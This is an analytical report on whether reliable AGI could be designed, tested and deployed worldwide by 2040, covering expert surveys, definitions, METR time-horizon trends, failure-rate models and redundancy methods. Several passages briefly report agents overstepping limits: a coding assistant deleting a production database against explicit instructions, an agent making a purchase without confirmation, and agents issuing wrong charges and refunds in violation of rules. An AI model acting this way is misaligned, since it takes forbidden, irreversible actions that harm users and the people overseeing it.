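# Can reliable AGI be designed, tested and put into use worldwide by 2040?

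## What the question asks and where AI stands in 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the whole range of mental work people do, rather than only play chess or read X-rays. Researchers have argued for decades about whether anyone could build such a system. In autumn 2023, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina asked the broader question of whether "nimble and reliable AGI" could be invented, designed, tested and in wide use around the world by 2040.

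In the centre's canvassing, Rainie and Anderson (2024) asked experts a narrower question: how likely was a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved? Of the 328 people who responded to at least one question, 231 answered the ones about AGI. On consensus, 19% chose "very likely", 26% "somewhat likely", 24% "somewhat unlikely" and 25% "very unlikely", and 6% did not know. In total, 45% thought consensus likely and 49% thought it unlikely, with 44% choosing either "very likely" or "very unlikely".

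The 45% concerns consensus among scientists, so it does not estimate the chance of tested worldwide use. Scientists could agree that a laboratory system is AGI before any hospital has approved it or companies around the world have bought it. A product could also spread worldwide while scientists still disagree about whether it is AGI. The centre gathered no written answers on AGI, so we can't tell whether the doubters doubted the technology or doubted that scientists would ever agree.

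The sample was not random either. The centre sent the questionnaire to 2,000 people, more than half of whom it had added to its database of experts that autumn, and encouraged them to pass the link on. Rainie and Anderson call the exercise non-scientific. Among respondents who gave a location, 62% were in North America. Among those who named a main area of interest, 33% were professors or teachers and 9% were technology developers or administrators. The centre canvassed experts again in the winter of 2025–26, and The Center Square reports that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. That figure is about AI in general, so it can't be used to update the earlier split on AGI.

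### The terms, and three levels of "wide use"

AGI here means one AI system, or one family of systems, that can do most mental work at the level of a skilled worker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, similarly defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above. Neither definition requires that anyone use the system. Researchers at Google DeepMind also deliberately left use out of their "Levels of AGI". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they reasoned that use is a poor test of capability because legal, ethical and safety constraints can keep a capable system out of use.

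A prototype is a system that shows an ability under favourable conditions, without evidence that it holds up in ordinary use.

A system is reliable to the extent that it does what it should consistently, keeps doing so when conditions change, has known limits, and causes limited harm when it fails. This definition follows *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which found four recurring dimensions in how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control treat reliability. Consistency means the same task gives the same result on every run. Robustness means performance holds up when an instruction is reworded or a tool times out. Predictability means the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Safety, in a narrow sense, means failures do limited damage.

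All four are separate from ability, as the formula for consistency shows. If p is the share of successes over many runs of a task, the task's score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, because users can plan around a system that never manages a certain job but not around one that unpredictably succeeds half the time.

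Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first users to general use, within and between countries. Everett Rogers's theory of diffusion, still the standard one, divides adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) summarises the theory as placing most failures in the last two stages, after an organisation has decided to adopt.

"Wide use" can then mean at least three different things. An accountant's work gives an example of each.

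- Level 1: AGI is on offer in most countries. An accountant in Lima or Lagos can pay for a system that drafts a client's annual accounts, then checks the draft and signs it.
- Level 2: people trust it to work unsupervised. The system closes the books and files the tax return, and nobody reads the return first. Somebody has settled in advance who pays if it is wrong.
- Level 3: it does much of the world's work, physical work included. Most firms leave their accounts to such systems, even the shop that keeps its receipts in a drawer, and robots count the warehouse stock that auditors now go and count themselves.

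Two people can share every belief about the technology and still give opposite answers about 2040 if one has level 1 in mind and the other level 3. Level 1 depends largely on release, because once a company has trained a model it can sell access over the internet to most of the world, and people adopt this kind of product quickly at home. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds that 39 to 45% of adults used generative AI in its fifth and sixth years, a share that personal computers took 22 years to reach and electric service 26. Firms have been slower to adopt it than their own workers, as they were with electricity and the PC. Level 3 also needs huge numbers of robots, power to run everything, and new procedures in millions of workplaces, none of which a better model provides by itself.

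In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. Some of the 69-year gap is probably due to wording, since one question was about tasks and the other about occupations, and Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years. The gap is decent evidence that experts distinguish capability from full automation, but it is a poor measure of how many years they expect between the two.

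### What AI can do in December 2026

More than a billion people now use AI. Agents, which are AI models that can use tools and carry out tasks of many steps on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In December 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that a leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, according to Sarma and colleagues. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that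 independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035, according to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The proof was one of a series of AI-assisted results within ten days, but VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still choose the problems, supply the first strategies and take responsibility for the results.

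AI models score lower on tests that more closely resemble office work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests workflow automation, according to OpenAI figures collected in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Agents also do things nobody asked for. In 2025, the coding company Replit's assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues open their paper with cases that include these two and a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. Such reports don't show how often failures happen, because they don't include the total number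 of tasks. Benchmarks are a better guide to reliability. The same researchers tested 15 models, all older than Astra, on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

### Whether AGI already exists

Some people say the first part of the question is settled. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same of Astra. AGI Society points out that neither cited a definition or a test.

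In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They sort the evidence into three tiers of rising difficulty: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problems, and revolutionary discoveries. They argue that current models pass the first two tiers and that hardly any human passes the third. Some object that models make things up. Johnson, writing for their university, reports their reply that people also have false memories and biases but are still considered generally intelligent. In their view, industry demands perfect reliability, but general intelligence does not require it.

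An even looser definition requires breadth but not depth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that generality arrived with the first large language models, because people could then ask a machine for an open-ended set of things, even if the answers were clumsy. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In the same article, the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

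Stricter definitions have so far led to a different conclusion. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people. The models of 2025 did well on knowledge and badly on storing long-term memories. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of DeepMind's levels puts current systems at "emerging" and short of "competent" AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked one claim that AGI had arrived against five families of definition, and the claim met only the one based purely on task performance. The result for the economic family was inconclusive for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones was the only scorer and used evidence from 2024 and 2025.

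That evidence is ageing quickly. One of the families that did not certify AGI measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on its benchmark. ARC Prize, the foundation behind that benchmark, has since moved to a harder version that puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The foundation warns against taking a full score as proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, accepts that the advance is real and says the key unknown is how robust the ability is. The gap between the two scores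 gives some support to that concern, because it shows that the ability a user sees can depend heavily on the software around the model.

This report defines AGI as AI that can do most mental work at the level of a skilled worker. By that definition, the best models of December 2026 are very strong prototypes. They meet the standard in mathematics and in a good deal of software work, but nobody has yet shown that they meet it across most office work. Whether AGI already exists matters less for the 2040 question than the heated debate suggests. Even if Chen and colleagues are right that it does, their definition deliberately leaves out reliability, testing and worldwide use, all of which would still have to be achieved.

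### Fourteen years

From now to the end of 2040 is about fourteen years. Quite a lot has to fit into them:

1. Models must become good at the rest of skilled mental work, including the parts that no computer can mark right or wrong.
2. Agents must fail far less often on long tasks.
3. Engineers must build dependable systems out of models that will still fail sometimes.
4. Somebody must test those systems for long enough to show that serious failures are rare.
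5. Regulators, professional bodies, insurers and courts must decide what the systems may do and who pays for mistakes.
6. Companies must build the chips and the electricity supply, and for level 3 the robots.
7. Organisations must rearrange their work around the technology.
8. Sellers must reach people and firms everywhere, including places with poor connections and little money.

Level 1 needs the ability, enough chips and a way to sell access. Level 2 also needs the low failure rate, the dependable engineering, the test evidence and the approvals. Level 3 needs everything on the list.

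Some of these steps can happen at the same time. Utilities can build power stations while committees write standards, and AI may itself shorten some of the work. But developers have to build a model before anyone can test it, and regulators have to wait for the test results. New models also arrive quickly. Sarma and colleagues count four major releases from four laboratories within 25 days in late 2025. After each release, somebody has to decide how much of the old test evidence still applies.

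## How the failure rate of AI agents grows with the length of a task

An agent that manages nearly every five-minute job can still fail most jobs that last a day, because a long job gives it more chances to go wrong. Before people can trust agents to work unsupervised (level 2), they need to know how steeply failures rise with the length of a task and how quickly newer models reduce them. The evaluation group METR has measured both for software tasks, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has done so for text-based tasks from almost every kind of job. If these trends continue, agents could do a day's work with 99% reliability between 2028 and 2032 according to METR's data, or between 2036 and 2039 according to MIT's.

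### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds with a stated probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure to express AI ability in human terms. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. When the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the expert, so the horizon measures the task's difficulty, not the model's running time.

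METR first measures how long people take to complete its tasks. Until the autumn of 2026, its task set had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scored every result. The people are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. Typically about four attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's figure instead. The contractors start each task without knowing the project. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is best thought of as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, and somebody who already knew the project would be quicker.

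Then the AI has its turn. METR gives it tools, runs it six times on each task, and has reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which links the chance of success p to the human time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α is higher for a more able model, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, and METR finds the 80% horizon in the same way. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Success rates can differ greatly between tasks near the 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

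METR publishes no 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure one, and any broken task could distort the result. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time on ten short tasks. Sixty runs should then produce less than one failure on average, so a single faulty scoring program would cause many more failures than the agent's own mistakes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. That may well be right, but the growth rate alone doesn't determine how long the 99% horizon is today.

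### The latest figures and the doubling time

GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes. METR now puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from roughly 3 to 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals are this wide because the test had few tasks left that the models could not do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

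In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. A working week is well above the 24 hours that Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed in January for the end of the year.

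The doubling time depends on the start date. *Time Horizon 1.1* puts it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The reported 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the last two. Seven months is a sensible slow case and four months a fairly fast one. Even the slow case may be too fast for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models directly on such tasks.

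Two reanalyses have tested how robust these numbers are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for error in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months of progress.

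METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, which gives a straight line. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption by refitting the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks with a flexible curve. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. The best models' advance from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step than their advance from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their direct estimate of each model's ability, rescaled to fit the chart, matched METR's points almost exactly, which is good evidence that the chart tracks real differences in ability, even where measuring them in minutes is misleading.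 But the longest of these tasks take a person about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the same relationship holds beyond that.

### Ord's half-life

Since nobody has measured a 99% horizon, anyone who wants one has to infer it from some theory of how agents fail. Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed the simplest. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes a constant hazard rate: in each minute of the task (human minutes, again) the agent has the same chance of failing, given that it has not failed yet. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and the 50% horizon T50 then plays the part of the half-life. The chance of getting through a task of length t is

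S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and the agent must get every one right. If so, current agents are poor at noticing and fixing their own earlier mistakes.

The 50% horizon also determines the horizon for any other success rate p, which is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times as long. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter, which is close given the noise. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides it by about ten. If the horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

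Human performance did not fit a constant hazard. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. One explanation is that people catch their own errors. Another, which Ord raises, is that the figures pool people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the stronger ones would make up a growing share of the successes on longer tasks, and the average curve would flatten.

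### Hazard that falls as the task goes on

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, the next simplest model that statisticians use for survival. It adds one number, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's formula. With k below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, with most values around 0.6. For people, it was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that this finding probably overturned his assumption of a constant hazard. Newer models failed less often at every task length, but k had barely changed over the years.

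It is less clear why the hazard falls. Perhaps agents that misread a task fail early, and those that understand it tend to finish. But Ord's point about mixtures applies to tasks as well as to people. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the pooled hazard falls even when the hazard within each task is constant. So the k of 0.6 may partly reflect METR's choice of tasks.

A falling hazard helps on very long tasks and hurts on short ones. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR could reliably measure before the November update. The two formulas give these failure rates:

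| Length of task for a person | Failure, constant hazard | Failure, Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.07% | 1.1% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| 1 hour | 4% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 37% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 75% | 65% |
| 160 hours | 99.9% | 94% |

The two columns are close near 16 hours, where METR has the most evidence, and far apart at the top of the table, at the high success rates a business would want. The 99% horizon is about 14 minutes under the constant hazard but about 50 seconds under the Weibull.

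METR's own curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of time (log-logistic), gives another answer. It fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. In the example, that ratio would make the 99% horizon about 17 minutes instead of 50 seconds. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before looking at the data, but thinks the larger lesson is that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The two curves in the example agree on the 50% horizon but differ twentyfold on the 99% horizon, which is the figure that matters for level 2.

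### From 16 hours to a dependable working day

Suppose the target is a task that takes a person eight hours, and the agent may fail one time in a hundred. An accountant who handed over a day's work on every working day would then lose two or three days a year. At 99.9% the accountant would lose about one day in four years. If each curve keeps its shape and simply slides towards longer tasks, the waiting time is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time:

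| Target for 8-hour tasks | Horizon at that success rate now | Doublings needed | Years at 4 months each | Years at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, constant hazard | 14 minutes | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 99%, Weibull | 50 seconds | 9.2 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 99.9%, constant hazard | 83 seconds | 8.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 99.9%, Weibull | 1 second | 14.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 |

Counting from December 2026, agents reach 99% reliability between summer 2028 and spring 2032, and 99.9% by mid-2035 even in the slowest case. Starting from a 40-hour week instead of 16 hours would make every date another five to nine months earlier. Progress might also be faster between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Under the Weibull model, nearly four of the nine doublings fall in that range.

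For software tasks with a clear right answer, the trend would reach the goal years before 2040, and only a large slowdown would delay it past that date.

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike much real work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based projections with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. The projected 80% horizon for 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes, and Google's was shorter still.

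The comparison has weaknesses. Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from a broader index of benchmark scores, not from a METR measurement. Critics have questioned that index and asked whether some of the companies' tasks were possible at all. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. An agent's 80% horizon of 12 minutes would have to double 10 to 13 times for the agent to reach 99% on eight-hour tasks. That would happen between about 2030 and 2034 if real-world horizons double as fast as benchmark ones, but Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizons grew much more slowly than projected between June and October.

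### Text-based work, marked by people who do the job

The MIT study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), tested models on a far wider range of work. The researchers took the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation and kept those where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. They used GPT-5 to write realistic examples of these tasks and gave them to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored each answer from 1 to 9, without being told it came from an AI. A score of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The study includes more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 evaluations.

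Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The success rate was lowest for legal tasks, at 50%. Length mattered surprisingly little. When a task took a person ten times as long, the success rate fell only from 60% to about 53%, and in roughly half of the job families, length had no statistically detectable effect. Mertens and colleagues also fitted METR's original data and found a slope four times as steep, at which the same tenfold increase would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34%.

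One study describes METR's pattern as a crashing wave, in which AI goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding within a short time, and workers get little warning. The study's own data look more like a rising tide, in which success rates improve on short and long tasks together. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that pace continues, models will reach success rates of 88 to 97% on most of the tasks studied by 2030, at the lowest acceptable quality. For work better than an average worker's, the projection is 78 to 91%.

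Those results are impressive for a draft that somebody will check but poor for unsupervised work. Cutting the failure rate from 30% in late 2025 to 1% takes about five halvings. If each halving takes 2.2 to 2.8 years, agents would reach 99% success between 2036 and 2039. Reaching 99.9% takes more than eight halvings, which would take until late 2043 at the earliest and perhaps until 2048.

A fixed halving time is probably a little too pessimistic. Mertens and colleagues calculated their halving time around the middle of the curve. In their logistic model, the odds of success grow at a steady rate, so the failure rate halves faster as success becomes more common. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% in five quarters multiplies the odds by about 1.4 a year. At that rate, success would reach 99% in about 2036 and 99.9% in about 2043, the early end of both ranges. Their own long extrapolation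 reaches near-perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035. They consider even that estimate aggressive, because it assumes that developers can keep adding computing power as quickly as before.

### Why the dates differ

Horizons grow faster in the MIT data than in METR's, doubling every 2.7 months, but the dates come out later because the MIT curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat. On such a curve, a small rise in success at every length greatly increases the length at which agents succeed half the time, so the horizon can grow quickly while the success rate rises by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Going from 70% to 99% on a task of fixed length takes about 12 doublings with the slope that Mertens and colleagues found in METR's data, and about 46 with the slope in their own. At 2.7 months each, 46 doublings take about ten years. Mertens and colleagues therefore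 prefer to measure progress by success rates, which is the better choice for anyone interested in reliability.

Mertens and colleagues tested whether several possible flaws in their own data could explain why one curve is steep and the other flat. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope of METR's curve. Errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the difference in slope only if a typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think the most likely reason is that METR's coding tasks usually have a definite answer, while most office tasks do not.

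The form of the test probably matters as well. Each model in the MIT study wrote a single reply of at most 700 words, and the question contained all the information it needed. A person might spend ten hours on the same task, but the model opened no files and used no software, so there was no long series of actions for an early mistake to spoil. Its failures were more often failures of quality, and an answer can be thin or badly judged at any length. Experienced workers may also disagree about what a manager would accept, in which case some of the remaining 30% is disagreement between markers that no model could remove.

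An agent that closes a company's books would have to carry out hundreds of dependent steps, as in METR's tasks, and make choices that only another accountant could assess, as in the MIT tasks. METR's figures are better for estimating how fast agents improve, because the models MIT tested all date from before September 2025 and were not working as agents, but the MIT figures better show how far that improvement extends beyond code. Given both sets of figures, agents will probably reach 99% reliability on a day's work in the early 2030s where a computer can check the result, and closer to the late 2030s where a person has to judge it.

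These dates depend on parts of the two curves that no one has yet observed. METR reports success rates up to 80%, and the best models in the MIT study were a little above 70%, so both curves have to be extrapolated to reach 99%, and further still to reach 99.9%. Both data sets also treat all failures as equal, so an agent that hands back an unfinished script gets the same score as one that deletes the client's records.

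## Building dependable systems from components that sometimes fail

Two agents with the same success rate can differ not only in how much harm their failures do but also in how predictable those failures are. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so its users learn what not to give it, while the other may fail without any pattern. Engineers need to know how a part fails before they can build a dependable system around it. They already build such systems with computers, which lose or flip bits all the time, by using error-correcting codes that repair the damage before anyone notices. Similar methods for AI agents work very well against random errors but much less well against mistakes that several models share. Most methods that do catch shared mistakes need either people or a source of facts outside the models.

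### What an average success rate hides

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University designed their tests to expose such differences. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that combine web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

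Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail one time in five, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were. They used these runs to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Outcome consistency shows most clearly what a success rate leaves out. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's chance of solving a given task. Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time even if one always solves the same 60 tasks in a hundred and never solves the rest, while the other has a 60% chance on every task. The first agent's outcome consistency is 1, and the second's is 0.04.

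| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five tries | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks solved five times out of five | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

A laboratory that counts the best of five tries would rate the erratic agent almost perfect. An airline would do better with the steady one, because its staff could learn which 40 requests to handle themselves. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task will by chance average about 0.2 on this measure instead of 0, so the published scores are somewhat too high for erratic agents.

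Consistency was low in every model tested. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt the same task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse on reworded requests.

Newer models' stated confidence did match their success rates better, and they broke the airline's rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But users of a perfectly calibrated agent may still be unable to tell which answers to check, as when it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer. On GAIA, agents had become no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse.

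Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of real work, that they ran each with only one set of supporting software, and that a language model judged the rule violations. They also switched off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

A model that is always right is also always consistent, so some may object that reliability doesn't need separate study. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tasks. For consistency, I expect the objection to become stronger over time, because the formula guarantees a score of at least 0.96 once average success reaches 99%. The objection doesn't hold for safety, because a 99% success rate puts no limit on the damage done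 in the remaining 1% of cases.

### Retries, small steps and votes

The simplest remedy is to try again. If a program can check whether a result is correct, five tries raise the erratic agent's success rate from 60% to 99%. Without such a check, nobody knows which of the five results to keep. Retrying does not help the steady agent, which fails on the same 40 tasks each time. An agent can safely redraft a letter, but retrying is dangerous when a failed attempt has already changed something, because the agent might, for example, pay the same refund twice.

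In a long task, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Splitting the work into small steps lets a system catch a mistake before the next step builds on it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme version of this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of making them all correctly. Leading models working alone could rarely solve it beyond five or six disks.

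Their system, MAKER, makes a fresh call to a language model for each move and supplies only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Several calls answer the same question, and the system accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and the wrong votes all go to a single rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

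1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is wrong one time in a thousand and a move needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, a wrong move wins about once in a billion decisions, and a full run of the 20-disk puzzle succeeds 99.9% of the time. Even if one vote in ten is wrong, requiring a lead of eight gives the run about a 98% chance of finishing without a mistake. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain affordable. Giving each agent several moves at once is far more expensive, because each added move lowers the chance that the whole sequence is right. MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model.

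Voting works only if the votes are wrong on different moves. In two runs over a random sample of 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. But in the full run, more moves had two wrong votes than chance would predict. Many of these votes came from answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, and MAKER reduced the problem by discarding such answers. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

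The puzzle also suits MAKER better than most work does. Meyerson and colleagues knew the steps in advance, put the winning strategy into every request and could compare answers exactly. They note that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a long plan. Some steps in an accountant's work are similar, such as copying the amount on an invoice into the right column. Deciding whether a roof repair is an expense or an investment is harder to settle by vote, because most of the models may prefer the same wrong answer, and more votes then make that answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, finds that MAKER's structure fits its theory. The theory doesn't cover open-ended debate between models, because a model can be persuasive, confident and wrong.

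### When two checkers miss the same error

An alternative to voting is to have a second model check the first one's work. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and fail independently, together they miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both checkers, such as the same false claim in their training data. Both checkers then miss the same 0.5% of errors. Their other misses, 4.5% of errors for each checker, overlap only by chance, on about 0.2% of errors. Together the checkers miss about 0.7% of errors, nearly three times as many as before.

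| Number of checkers | Errors missed, no shared cause | A tenth of misses shared | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

A second checker is worth having in every column. A third helps a great deal only if it fails independently of the others. If the checkers share a tenth of their misses, adding more checkers cannot bring the total below 0.5%.

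Software engineers met this problem, known as correlated failure, forty years ago. They had hoped to make software dependable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle. The versions were very reliable individually, but a follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), reported that two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

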